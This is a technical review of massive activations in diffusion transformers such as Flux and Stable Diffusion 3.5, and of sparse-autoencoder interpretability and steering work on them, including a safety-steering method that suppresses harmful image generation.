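Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, describe massive activations in PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude is about 100 times the median magnitude in its feature map. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, one of the 2,432 channels (number 676) meets this threshold. In Flux, two of the 3,072 channels (numbers 154 and 1,446) do. These channels are the same for every picture, and their values are large at every image position.

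Language models and vision transformers have massive activations too, but only on certain tokens. In language models, they mostly occur on the first token of a text and on delimiters such as punctuation. In vision transformers, they tend to occur on patches with little content, such as plain background. Researchers can leave these tokens out of their analysis. This doesn't work for a diffusion transformer, because every image token has massive activations.

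Gan and colleagues ranked the channels by average magnitude and measured how much each varies across the patches of an image. The table gives each channel's mean and spread.

| Channel, ranked by magnitude | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | −44.51 ± 0.50 | 40.66 ± 3.99 |
| 2nd | 2.03 ± 1.39 | −31.62 ± 8.50 |
| 10th | −0.18 ± 2.36 | −0.41 ± 3.16 |
| 20th | −0.25 ± 2.07 | 0.49 ± 2.92 |
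| Median | 0.21 | 0.13 |

They conclude that massive activations hold little local information, because the largest channel varies little relative to its mean. This is convincing for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where channel 676 is close to constant, but less so for Flux, where both massive channels vary more across the picture in absolute terms than the 10th and 20th channels do. Variation shouldn't be judged relative to the mean, because adding a constant to a channel doesn't change the information it carries about how patches differ.

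In Flux, the large channel also varies, so it both distorts cosine similarity and adds to the variance that a sparse autoencoder is trained to explain. A large constant channel, as in the other model, distorts cosine similarity but adds nothing to that variance.

### What a shared channel does to cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. To illustrate the effect of a massive channel, suppose that two tokens both have the value 100 in one channel. Their remaining channels form vectors of length 10 at right angles to each other, so apart from the shared channel the tokens have nothing in common. Their cosine similarity is

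$$\frac{100^2 + 0}{100^2 + 10^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}100} \approx 0.99 .$$

If the remaining channels were identical, the similarity would be 1. The shared channel therefore squeezes the range from unrelated to identical into the top hundredth of the scale.

The shared channel can change which candidate ranks first when tokens differ in length. If it only squeezed the scores together, the best match could still come first by a small margin. Suppose we are matching one of these tokens against two candidates. Outside the shared channel, candidate A points in exactly the same direction as the token and has length 25, while candidate B is at right angles to it and has length 5. A scores 1 and B scores 0 without the shared channel, but they score 0.989 and 0.994 with it, so the search returns the unrelated token. Once a large constant dominates the vectors, cosine similarity behaves like ordinary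 distance between the remaining parts, and tokens whose remaining part is short tend to score higher.

### How adaptive layer normalisation rescales the channels

One of the two places where AdaLN affects massive channels is the gate, which scales each channel of a block's output before the output joins the residual stream. Gan and colleagues plotted the gate beside the activations and found that both peak in the same channels, so researchers can use the gate to locate massive channels. They suggest that the gate also causes the massive activations by concentrating the blocks' output in those channels. The plots can't show this, since training might produce both peaks for some other reason. Language models develop massive activations without AdaLN, so it can't be necessary for them in general. A more direct test would be to shrink the gate in one of these channels and see whether the large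 values disappear.

AdaLN acts again when the next layer reads the residual stream. Its normalisation step, LayerNorm, subtracts one number from all of a token's channels and divides them all by another, so a massive channel stays massive relative to the others. Gan and colleagues' plots of features after LayerNorm still show the spikes. AdaLN then applies a different scale and shift to each channel, which reduces the spikes. The attention and MLP layers of a diffusion transformer therefore work on a rescaled version of the stream, so a researcher who studies the raw stream sees the channels in different proportions from the ones these layers receive.

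Gan and colleagues' training-free method, DiTF (Diffusion Transformer Feature), therefore extracts features in the form the model's own layers use. It adds noise to a photograph, runs it through the network as far as a middle block, and applies the model's AdaLN weights to the activations. It then zeroes the few channels whose values are still unusually large, a step called channel discard.

They tested the features on SPair-71k, a benchmark of matching points in pairs of photographs. Given the left ear of one cat, the method has to find the left ear of another by looking for the patch with the most similar features. A match counts if it is within a tenth of the object's size from the correct point. AP-10K is a similar test on animals. The U-Net baseline is DIFT, an earlier method that uses features from Stable Diffusion 2.1. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images.

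| Features | SPair-71k (%) | AP-10K, same species (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flux, raw | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| Flux, with AdaLN | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Flux, with AdaLN and channel discard | 67.1 | 62.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, with both steps | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (U-Net) | 57.7 | 50.3 |
| DINOv2 | 55.6 | 60.9 |

On SPair-71k, raw Flux features score about half as much as the U-Net's, while rescaled Flux features score 9.4 points more than the U-Net's. Flux's weights are the same in both cases, so the low score came from how the features were read and is a poor guide to what Flux represents. The higher score doesn't show that transformers make better features than U-Nets, because Flux is much larger and newer than the U-Net tested, Stable Diffusion 2.1. On HPatches, which tests exact geometric alignment, the U-Net still scored higher, at 45.6% against 41.9% at the strictest tolerance.

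Most of the improvement depends on the timestep. When Gan and colleagues computed Flux's AdaLN weights from the timestep alone, the SPair-71k score rose from 29.9 to 60.9. Weights computed from the prompt alone lowered it to 20.3. For Stable Diffusion 3, the score rose from 24.8 to 54.6 with the timestep alone and fell to 17.9 with the prompt alone.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the massive channels, because AdaLN rescales all 3,072 channels of Flux and some of the benefit may come from the ordinary ones. The ablation adds AdaLN first and channel discard second, so it doesn't include a score for raw features with only the two massive channels removed. Testing that would be simple and would show whether massive activations account for all of the 35-point gap or only part of it.

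### Dictionaries that reconstruct only a few channels

A sparse autoencoder compares no tokens with each other, but it does minimise squared error, which makes it sensitive to channels with high variance. As an illustration, take 1,000 channels, one with a standard deviation of 10 and 999 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The large channel's share of the total variance is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 999 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{100}{109.99} \approx 91\% .$$

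A dictionary can reach an explained variance of 0.91 with two features, one for values above the channel's average and one for values below it, even if all its other features are dead. Also reproducing half the variance of the other 999 channels would raise the score by less than 0.05.

Training pushes a dictionary towards this outcome. In a TopK autoencoder, the reconstruction error trains only the $k$ features selected for each activation. At first, nearly all of the error comes from the large channel, so features that point along it reduce the loss most and keep being selected. The rest are rarely selected, so they hardly change and eventually die.

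This fits what Shabalin and colleagues saw in Flux Schnell. Without normalisation, their autoencoders could explain more than 60% of the variance even though over 99% of the features were dead. An auxiliary loss like the one Surkov and colleagues used to keep features alive didn't solve the problem. The dictionaries were too small in practice, but the fewer than 1,000 features that survived seemed interpretable.

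Shabalin and colleagues then used principal component analysis (PCA) and found that most of the variance lies in the first few dozen components, which they describe as unusual for a text model. The dimensions with the most variance are also aligned with individual channels. Shabalin and colleagues call this perplexing and suggest that these dimensions might hold CLIP embeddings, the noise in the latent, or positions in the image. Massive activations could also contribute, but only two channels in Flux pass Gan and colleagues' threshold, too few to account for a few dozen components. The imbalance probably extends to many channels whose activations are large but not massive.

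Their solution was to whiten the activations before training. They used the first few batches of data to compute a PCA rotation $W$, applied it to each activation vector, and then standardised each component:

$$x' = \frac{Wx - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each component. After this, every component has the same variance, so ignoring the small ones is as costly as ignoring the large ones. The share of dead features fell below 30%. Standardising the original channels without the rotation worked about equally well, as one would expect if the variance is concentrated in individual channels.

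Whitening changes what the dictionary learns, because a component that varies very little, perhaps only because of noise, counts as much as one that shapes the whole picture. It doesn't limit where the finished dictionary can be used, since the transformation can be reversed or built into the autoencoder's weights. Explained variance in the whitened space is a different quantity from explained variance in the original space, so anyone comparing a Flux dictionary with an SDXL Turbo dictionary has to state which they used.

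In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of preprocessing more systematically by training 150 autoencoders on five layers of each of two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They used three kinds of autoencoder: TopK; L1, which penalises the sum of the coefficients; and JumpReLU, which sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero. They trained each kind on raw activations, on activations centred in two different ways, and on activations normalised per token in two different ways.

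One TopK autoencoder, trained on raw activations from layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, was nearly perfect by the usual score, with an explained variance of 0.9997, but it had almost no features to interpret. Only 1.5% of its features were active at all during the last 256,000 training tokens. Xu and colleagues try to interpret a feature only if it is active on at least 64 different images, and 0.5% of the features they sampled from this autoencoder met that requirement.

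Centring means subtracting a typical activation vector from every activation. Xu and colleagues used either the mean or the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Both generally increased the share of features in use across models, layers and kinds of autoencoder. Centred TopK dictionaries had the highest median share of features active on enough images. On a steering benchmark, centring improved results in 22 of 24 comparisons for L1 and JumpReLU, but it didn't consistently help TopK, which already had more than 12,000 usable features in the middle layers. The failure at layer 2 is therefore an extreme case that a researcher working only on middle layers might never see.

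Centring removes constant offsets, such as the −44.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which the dictionary would otherwise have to reproduce for every token. But it leaves the variance of every channel unchanged, so it can't fully correct for massive channels and would make no difference in the example with 1,000 channels. Flux's massive channels have large offsets and also vary, so they may need rescaling as well. Xu and colleagues varied the preprocessing, not the channels themselves, so their sweep doesn't show that massive activations caused the low usage. The explanation is plausible, though, because Gan and colleagues found massive channels in PixArt-α, a relative of Nitro-1-PixArt.

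### The dispute over what the channels do

Whether it is safe to rescale or delete these channels depends on what they contribute to the picture. A team of mostly the same people who developed DiTF argues that the channels produce fine detail, while a second team argues that they carry the meaning of the prompt.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, disrupted the massive activations in a single layer of Stable Diffusion 3. The pictures kept their objects, colours and layout but lost textures and small parts such as eyes and hair. The researchers then used automatic scores to compare each picture with its undisrupted version. On BLIPScore and CLIPScore, which measure how well a picture matches its prompt, the disrupted version scored higher 46.2% and 51.2% of the time, which is close to a tie. On HPSv2.1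 and LAION-Aesthetics, which predict how much people would like a picture, it scored higher only 2.8% and 7.8% of the time. Disrupting the same number of randomly chosen other channels had almost no visible effect.

These results show that the massive channels matter for image quality, and that Stable Diffusion 3 can still follow the prompt when the massive channels in one layer are disrupted. The evidence that they matter for detail in particular is weaker, because it depends on the example images; the two quality scores rate the whole picture.

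The same study found that the massive channel in Stable Diffusion 3 stays near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grows steadily as the noise decreases during denoising. The researchers found similar trends in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also reports similar trends in DiT-XL, a model that generates pictures from class labels. Since diffusion models settle the layout early and the detail late, a channel that is largest at the end fits the researchers' account. The growth would fit equally well if the channel only carried information to later layers about how much noise is left.

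The team also uses the effect to improve pictures. Their Detail Guidance runs part of the network a second time with the massive channels suppressed, then pushes the prediction away from the degraded result:

$$\hat D = D + w\,(D - D_{\text{suppressed}}).$$

On Stable Diffusion 3 without classifier-free guidance, this raised the HPSv2.1 score from 21.84 to 28.65. Suppressing random channels instead raised it to only 23.42, which supports the view that the massive channels have a special role. The method also works on selected regions. In the example pictures, applying guidance at one object's tokens sharpens that object and barely changes the rest of the scene.

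*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion after testing five models: Flux Schnell, Flux Dev, Qwen-Image, SANA 1.5 and FLUX.2-klein, a newer four-step model from Black Forest Labs. Zeroing the channels with the largest average values in all layers and at all denoising steps sharply reduced both image quality and agreement with the prompt. Zeroing the same number of channels with the smallest averages had little effect. Zeroing channels of the text tokens reduced agreement with the prompt about as much as zeroing channels of the image tokens, but reduced image quality less.

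Turri and colleagues then tested whether the large channels show where things are in the picture. They used the 12 largest image channels to cluster the image tokens into two groups. In FLUX.2-klein, the groups matched the main subject and the background with an overlap score of about 0.5 (1 is a perfect match) at the best layer. The 12 smallest channels scored about 0.2, and random channels fell in between. The best layer was number 11 in Flux Dev and number 56, the last, in Flux Schnell. The two models have the same layout, but the researchers ran Schnell for a single step, so its first layers receive pure noise and the subject can only take shape within that pass. The Dev measurement comes from the last of 28 steps, when the input already shows the subject.

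Their main evidence about meaning comes from copying activations between runs. They generated two pictures from the same noise with different prompts. During the second run, they replaced the largest channels in the middle layers with the values from the first run, but only at the positions of the first picture's subject. The result combined the first prompt's subject with the second prompt's scene. When they replaced these channels at every position in Flux Schnell, the second picture became almost identical to the first.

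The best transplants moved 1,024 channels in every model except SANA 1.5, where they moved 512. In Flux, 1,024 channels are a third of the total, and only two meet Gan and colleagues' threshold. Turri and colleagues call all 1,024 massive, but most of them can't be anywhere near 100 times the median. Turri and colleagues' controls also weaken the case that the largest channels are special. The table compares transplants of 1,024 channels chosen in three ways, all using their preferred method for selecting positions. The score multiplies the result's similarities to the first and second pictures, as measured with DINOv2, so a high score requires similarity to both.

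| Model | Largest channels | Smallest channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 20.1 | 18.6 | 14.8 |
| Flux Dev | 19.2 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 18.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| SANA 1.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 16.0 |

Qwen-Image is the only model in which the largest channels clearly transfer more than the others. In the other four models, a third of the channels seems to carry enough of the picture to transplant a subject, and it matters little which third. The smallest channels exclude the massive ones, so the meaning of the prompt must also be present outside the massive channels.

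The two teams' findings are therefore more compatible than their titles suggest. The level of one or two extreme channels depends on the timestep and hardly at all on the prompt, so swapping such a channel between two prompts should change little. This fits Turri and colleagues' report that small transplants leave the picture close to the second prompt. Hundreds of less extreme channels carry what the picture shows. Nobody has yet transplanted only the channels that pass the hundredfold threshold, which would test this reading directly.

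Setting a massive channel to zero also has a side effect that complicates both teams' deletion experiments. LayerNorm divides a token's channels by their overall spread, and a massive channel makes up much of that spread. Stable Diffusion 3 has 1,536 channels. If one of them is 150 and the others have a typical size of 2 (an invented figure), the spread is

$$\sqrt{150^2/1{,}536 + 2^2} \approx 4.3 .$$

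Without the massive channel it is 2, so the next LayerNorm makes every other channel about 2.2 times larger than usual. The picture may then get worse because the remaining channels have the wrong scale, not because the deleted channel contained detail or meaning. Replacing the massive channel with its average value at that timestep could separate the two explanations, since this would remove its spatial pattern and leave the normalisation almost unchanged.

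### Whether removal cleans a probe or deletes signal

A linear probe should in theory cope with massive channels, because it can give a large channel a small weight. Rescaling the channels by fixed amounts therefore doesn't change the best possible fit. But researchers often penalise large weights or stop training early, and both practices favour large channels.

On ADE20K, a benchmark for classifying every pixel in an image, Gan and colleagues trained a segmentation layer on frozen Flux features. It scored 44.8 on raw features and 54.8 with AdaLN, compared with 54.4 for a method based on Stable Diffusion's U-Net. Training a readout therefore doesn't remove the problem by itself. The size of the drop depends on the setup, though, since the team's 2026 study reports 51.2 for features without its correction.

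In the 2026 study, Gan and colleagues also revise their earlier view that massive channels hold little local information. Maps of these channels show structured patterns across the picture, and the team now recommends keeping and normalising the channels. To test this, they started from features rescaled with AdaLN and added the massive channels back, either at their original size or after normalising each channel across the picture.

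| Features | SPair-71k (higher is better) | ADE20K (higher is better) | NYUv2 depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLN only | 64.4 | 55.5 | 0.231 |
| With massive channels at original size | 63.8 | 55.2 | 0.239 |
| With massive channels normalised | 64.7 | 56.1 | 0.220 |

The massive channels make every result slightly worse at their original size but slightly better after normalisation, when they reduce the depth error by about 5%. So removing them deletes some signal, most noticeably about depth. But the differences are small and reported without error bars, and in the earlier study, setting the remaining large channels to zero improved point matching on SPair-71k by 1.8 points. For a probe, the safer choice is to rescale the channels first and delete them only if a comparison shows that this helps.

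The level of the massive channels also changes with the timestep, so scaling computed at one timestep may not work for probes and dictionaries that cover several denoising steps. Shabalin and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders on single-step generations, so their whitening fits the statistics of pure noise and might not suit later steps.

### The evidence from U-Nets and distilled models

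The evidence that U-Nets don't have massive activations comes mainly from one model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. Gan and colleagues plotted its activations beside those of the diffusion transformers and found that the U-Net's were smoothly distributed, without spikes. They didn't include SDXL, whose U-Net has blocks of up to ten transformer layers and might behave differently.

Surkov and colleagues' dictionaries for SDXL Turbo had no dead features, which would be surprising if a few channels dominated the variance. This evidence is only indirect, because those dictionaries were trained on the updates that blocks add to the residual stream, while Shabalin and colleagues used the stream itself. A channel that gains a little in the same direction at every block can become very large in the stream without standing out in any single update. Training an autoencoder on the residual stream of SDXL Turbo,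 or on the updates of Flux Schnell, would show whether the difference in dead features comes from the architecture or from the choice of activations.

Few-step distillation doesn't seem to even out the variance across channels. Shabalin and colleagues measured the concentrated variance in Flux Schnell, a few-step model, and both models in Xu and colleagues' sweep generate pictures in one step. For any of these models, high explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary works unless the researchers also report how many of its features are in use.

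## Sparse features retrained in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5

By whitening the activations, Shabalin and colleagues trained dictionaries on Flux Schnell in which most features stayed alive. We can therefore ask the same questions about Flux that Surkov and colleagues asked about SDXL Turbo: whether single features have clear meanings, whether automatic labels capture those meanings, and whether adding a feature changes the picture accordingly. Surkov and colleagues also trained a dictionary on Flux Schnell. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Flux Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to suppress harmful pictures. All three teams trained new dictionaries for the transformers, so their successes are mostly evidence that the approach can be replicated by retraining.

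### Two kinds of dictionary for Flux Schnell

Shabalin and colleagues mostly used one-step pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, which Flux represents as a 16 by 16 grid of image tokens. They mainly studied the residual stream at double-stream block 18, about halfway through the model's parameters. If the numbering starts at zero, as it usually does in code, this is the last of the 19 double-stream blocks. They trained each dictionary on 30 million token vectors, less than a tenth of the 384 million that Surkov and colleagues used for each block of SDXL Turbo. The dictionary that Shabalin's group chose for labelling has 64,000 features, at most 64 of which are active at any position.

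They compared it with a cheaper method from research on language models, inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA). The entries of an ITDA dictionary are actual activation vectors, each copied from one patch of one training picture. The dictionary $W$ grows by taking in the activations that it still reconstructs badly:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \cup \{\, x : E(x, \hat x_{W_t}) > \tau \,\} .$$

Here $E$ is the share of the variance that the reconstruction $\hat x_{W_t}$ misses, and $\tau$ is a threshold. ITDA has no trained encoder. Instead, to describe a new activation, an algorithm called gradient pursuit selects the dictionary entry that best matches the part not yet explained, updates the coefficients, and repeats until it reaches the allowed number of entries. Building the dictionary takes minutes, and a researcher can trace every entry back to the patch it came from.

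At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed Flux's activations better than the sparse autoencoder (SAE) did, but that doesn't mean its entries better describe what Flux represents. ITDA uses more computation on each activation because it searches for good coefficients each time, whereas an SAE encoder computes them in a single pass. Shabalin and colleagues also normalised the activations differently for the two methods, applying the PCA rotation only for the SAE.

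### Labels from a vision-language model

Because 64,000 features are too many to name by hand, Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts images, to describe the features and score the descriptions. As the explainer, it received the pictures on which a feature was most active, with the active patches painted blue. It described the highlighted parts of each picture, then named the pattern they had in common. As the scorer, it received one picture with its blue patches and the explainer's description, and rated the description's accuracy from 0 to 1. They prompted the scorer to be very critical and to give vague descriptions a low score.

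The pipeline adapts a test for language models called detection scoring, in which the judge has to tell examples that activate a feature from examples that don't. A description that is too broad fails that test because it also fits the inactive examples. Shabalin and colleagues report using the most activating pictures and don't mention any inactive ones. If a feature is active only on dogs and the explainer calls it "the animal in the picture", the description fits every highlighted patch, so only the instruction about vagueness would lower its score. They also don't say whether the explainer had already used the scorer's pictures. If it had, a high score would show that Gemini can describe those pictures, but not that its description predicts where the feature will be active in others.

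Shabalin and colleagues present the scores as histograms, without averages. The SAE and ITDA have similar distributions, and the neurons of Flux's MLPs generally score lower. SAE features were also more specific than neurons in SDXL Turbo, although Surkov and colleagues measured specificity differently. Several Flux neurons scored exceptionally high, however. These neurons were active on connected areas with a fixed meaning, and Shabalin and colleagues think they probably help cause what appears there. The histograms leave out features that are never active, so dead features don't lower the SAE's scores.

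Although the scores were similar, the researchers found that ITDA features typically captured colours, textures and regions of the picture, while SAE features captured objects such as hats and faces. SAE features also covered the relevant area more completely, whereas ITDA features were active on scattered patches. A feature for red patches can get a perfect score because "red areas" is a literal, specific description that is easy to check, but such a feature is of little use for removing a hat from an image.

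The difference may arise because an ITDA entry contains everything Flux represented about one patch. An entry copied from a red felt hat combines the colour, the material, the object and its surroundings. Other patches are more likely to share the colour than the whole combination, so the most activating pictures may have colour in common. SAE training can separate these properties if they occur in different combinations across the data.

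### A control with random weights

Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline might give high scores to features that track simple properties of the picture, such as colour. The concern comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about language, so a good test of learned features should give it a low score.

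Heap and colleagues had a language model explain 100 features from each dictionary. A judge then read texts with certain words marked and decided whether the feature was active on those words. For the largest model, trained and random networks scored about the same. In another control, they replaced each word's vector in the trained network with new random numbers every time the word appeared. Scores then fell to near chance, so the judge wasn't simply approving everything. Scores differed more between trained and random networks in small models, and an earlier study by other researchers also found a clear gap in a one-layer transformer.

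A random network can score well because it doesn't necessarily destroy the structure of its input. Suppose that an input $x = Dz$ is a sum of a few directions, with most entries of $z$ equal to zero. A random weight matrix $R$ turns it into

$$Rx = (RD)z .$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find features in $Rx$ that correspond to words in the text, even though $R$ is untrained. This argument covers only a single linear layer. Heap and colleagues also ran small experiments with random nonlinear networks, whose outputs looked at least as sparse as their inputs. They leave open which mechanism explains the result for full transformers.

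They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models. Features in the random networks tended to be active on one word or a few at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained networks were active on a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The label scores didn't reflect this difference, much as Shabalin and colleagues' scores didn't reflect the difference between hats and colours.

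None of the three teams that trained dictionaries on Flux ran the random-network control. Shabalin and colleagues leave it to future work. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues compared their features with neurons, principal components and random pictures, but all of these came from the trained model. Xue and colleagues don't label individual features, but they too would need the control to show that their dictionaries contain learned concepts.

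The random-weights control is harder to run on an image generator than on a language model. Researchers can feed the same text to a trained and a random language model, so the judge sees the same words either way. But a Flux with random weights produces no recognisable picture on which to highlight activations. One solution would be to run the random network on the same noise and prompt as the trained one, then overlay its activations on the trained model's picture.

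In one-step generation, this random network would receive the prompt and pure noise. Attention would spread information about the prompt over all the image tokens, so a feature might be active throughout pictures of kitchens and get a sensible label. The feature would have much more trouble following the outline of a hat, because the hat isn't in the input yet. Sharp outlines in Shabalin and colleagues' one-step examples are therefore better evidence of learned features than good labels are. In later steps, the input contains a rough picture, and a random network could pass on the picture's colours and edges.

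### Steering Flux with single features

Shabalin and colleagues steered Flux by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream inside a rectangle of the picture. The effect often matched the pictures on which the feature was most active, but the prompt usually had to suit the feature already. A feature for anime style changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts.

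In their examples, they steered only during the first five of seven denoising steps, because steering during all seven produced visible artefacts. The SAEs were trained on activations from one-step generations, so the activations steered after the first step were of a kind absent from the training data. This mismatch might contribute to the artefacts, but so might the greater total strength of adding the direction at seven steps instead of five. Comparing five and seven steps at the same total strength would help to separate the two explanations.

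Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related to it. This may depend more on depth than on the transformer design. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues found that features of up.0.0, a block on the up path, edit local details well if the context is relevant. Features of the earlier block down.2.1 can change the whole composition. A fair comparison would steer Flux at several depths, but Shabalin and colleagues primarily studied block 18.

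Surkov and colleagues trained their own Flux Schnell dictionary on the same block. They chose it because its activations have larger norms than in other layers, and because it had appeared influential in experiments with layer removal, activation copying and simple steering. They ran a million prompts and sampled a tenth of the image tokens from each picture, for a total of about 410 million vectors. As in SDXL Turbo, they used the block's update, not the full residual stream. The dictionary has 12,288 features, with at most 20 active at a time.

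Surkov and colleagues describe this dictionary without reporting its share of dead features or its explained variance, so it is unclear whether Flux's dead features come from the architecture or from training on the residual stream.

To steer, they added the feature to the output of every layer from block 18 onwards. If block 18 is the last double-stream block, this means 39 additions in each pass. Each addition stays in the residual stream, so with a direction $f$ and strength $\alpha$, the layers after the last addition receive up to

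$$39\,\alpha f$$

on top of the ordinary activations, apart from whatever the layers do in response. In SDXL Turbo, a single-feature edit adds the direction at one block. The Flux edits are therefore much less local, and they can't show that the feature has its effect through block 18. The repeated additions may also explain why Surkov and colleagues report high-quality results while Shabalin and colleagues found steering so dependent on the prompt.

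Surkov and colleagues' examples include four-step pictures from Flux Schnell and 25-step pictures from Flux Dev, all with features learned from one-step Schnell. For the Dev pictures, they reused these features directly in a second model that has the same teacher as Schnell. They didn't score the results, so we know that some features work on Dev but not how many.

Neither team reports how often a feature's label predicts the effect of steering with it, and work on language models gives reason to check. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets features of Google's Gemma models separately by what activates them and by what they change when someone intervenes on them. The two interpretations differed for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also describes the link between a feature's interpretability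 and its usefulness for steering as unclear. In Flux, all the labels come from what activates a feature, so a high label score isn't evidence that steering will work.

### One dictionary for several kinds of harmful content

Xue and colleagues built SafeDIG, a system that changes a generator's activations to stop it drawing harmful content. They start with pairs of prompts, such as a violent scene and a minimal rewrite that keeps the subject, style and layout but removes the violence. For each pair, they record the activations $a^{+}$ for the safe prompt and $a^{-}$ for the harmful one, and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference,

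$$a = a^{+} - a^{-} .$$

This dictionary's features represent differences between safe and harmful versions of a scene, so they aren't directly comparable with Shabalin and colleagues' features for hats and faces.

In Flux Dev, Xue and colleagues trained dictionaries at the text encoder, at double-stream block 18, where text and image information mix, and at single-stream block 37, the last before the output. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, they steered at the text encoder or at transformer block 36. A routing score ranks the possible positions before training. The score is higher where the differences between safe and harmful activations resemble both the name of the harmful category and the image tokens, and where they give stable edits across prompts and timesteps. It also includes penalties for computation and for the size of the edit.

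The SAE first learns from six categories: self-harm, hate, illegal activity, shocking content, violence and harassment. To extend its dictionary to sexual content, Xue and colleagues then freeze the encoder and retrain only the decoder on a small set of sexual prompts, mixed with some examples from the original categories. They reason that the encoder holds a reusable list of safety features, while the decoder has to adapt to how these features appear in the new activations. Training fewer parameters also reduces the risk of overfitting to a few examples.

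During generation, SafeDIG moves the activation either towards the dictionary's reconstruction or away from the part that the harmful features reconstruct. The encoder was trained only on differences between activations, but the user's prompt has no safe twin, so here the encoder receives a whole activation. Xue and colleagues don't test how well the features carry over from differences to whole activations.

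The evaluation of SafeDIG used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, with ten pictures per prompt. Two automatic classifiers checked each picture, which counted as unsafe if either one flagged it. The table gives the results for Flux Dev across all seven categories.

| Method on Flux Dev | Prompts with at least one unsafe picture (%) | Unsafe pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
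| No intervention | 54.0 | 24.7 |
| Text encoder, original decoder | 56.3 | 19.7 |
| Text encoder, adapted decoder | 56.0 | 20.5 |
| Double-stream block, original decoder | 60.7 | 24.3 |
| Double-stream block, adapted decoder | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| Single-stream block, original decoder | 57.6 | 21.8 |
| Single-stream block, adapted decoder | 60.1 | 24.4 |
| SafeDIG without SAE transfer | 46.5 | 16.9 |
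| Full SafeDIG | 38.0 | 11.5 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the full system reduces the share of unsafe pictures from 45.7% to 25.7%. The dictionaries do less on their own. At every fixed position, with or without adaptation, slightly more prompts produce at least one unsafe picture than in the unmodified model. The best of these settings, the adapted double-stream dictionary, leaves the number of affected prompts about the same but lowers the average number of unsafe pictures per affected prompt from 4.6 to 3.5.

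When Xue and colleagues remove the SAE transfer, about half of the full system's improvement remains. They say this leaves only the routing, but choosing a position can't change a picture unless something intervenes there. An appendix mentions a rule that allows, rewrites or drops prompts according to their similarity to a list of unsafe concepts. The published ablation doesn't show whether this rule was active. If it was, part of the improvement came from filtering prompts rather than from sparse features.

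The double-stream results are the best evidence that features carry over to new content. For sexual content, the dictionary with its original decoder barely lowers the share of unsafe pictures, from 16.5% without intervention to 16.2%. With the adapted decoder, the share falls to 11.8%. So the encoder can be reused at this block, but only with an adapted decoder.

The improvement is hard to attribute to the encoder for two reasons. First, steering uses the decoder's columns as its directions, so retraining the decoder replaces the part of the dictionary that changes the picture. Second, the original categories also improved. Unsafe pictures from the shocking prompts fell from 34.4% to 27.3%, a larger drop than for the sexual prompts that the adaptation targeted. The extra training may have made the decoder better in general. Xue and colleagues could test this by continuing to train on the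 original categories alone, and could test the encoder's contribution by fitting a decoder to a frozen encoder with random weights.

This is reuse across content within one model, because Xue and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for Flux Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and didn't move features between them. They also adapted SAeUron, an SAE method that Cywiński and Deja developed mainly for U-Nets, to both transformers. It lowered the share of unsafe pictures by 3.7 percentage points on Flux Dev and 6.1 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but raised the share of affected prompts on both. A method can therefore run on a transformer but lose much of its value there, although Xue and colleagues, who have a competing method, might not have adapted SAeUron as well as possible.

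### How the evidence compares with SDXL Turbo

Researchers have repeated some of the SDXL Turbo tests on transformers, but usually in a weaker form.

| Question | SDXL Turbo | Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dictionary reconstruct the activations? | Yes, for four blocks | Yes, for several blocks of Flux Schnell |
| Do features have clear meanings? | Similarity scores for four blocks, captions for one | Label scores for one block of Flux Schnell |
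| Is a feature active when its concept is present? | In 60% of pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts | Not measured |
| Does a single feature cause what its label describes? | Similarity scores for one block | Selected examples |
| Do groups of features change pictures as intended? | RIEBench, 296 edits | Rates of unsafe pictures on 4,703 prompts |
| Do labels score lower on a random network? | Not measured | Not measured |

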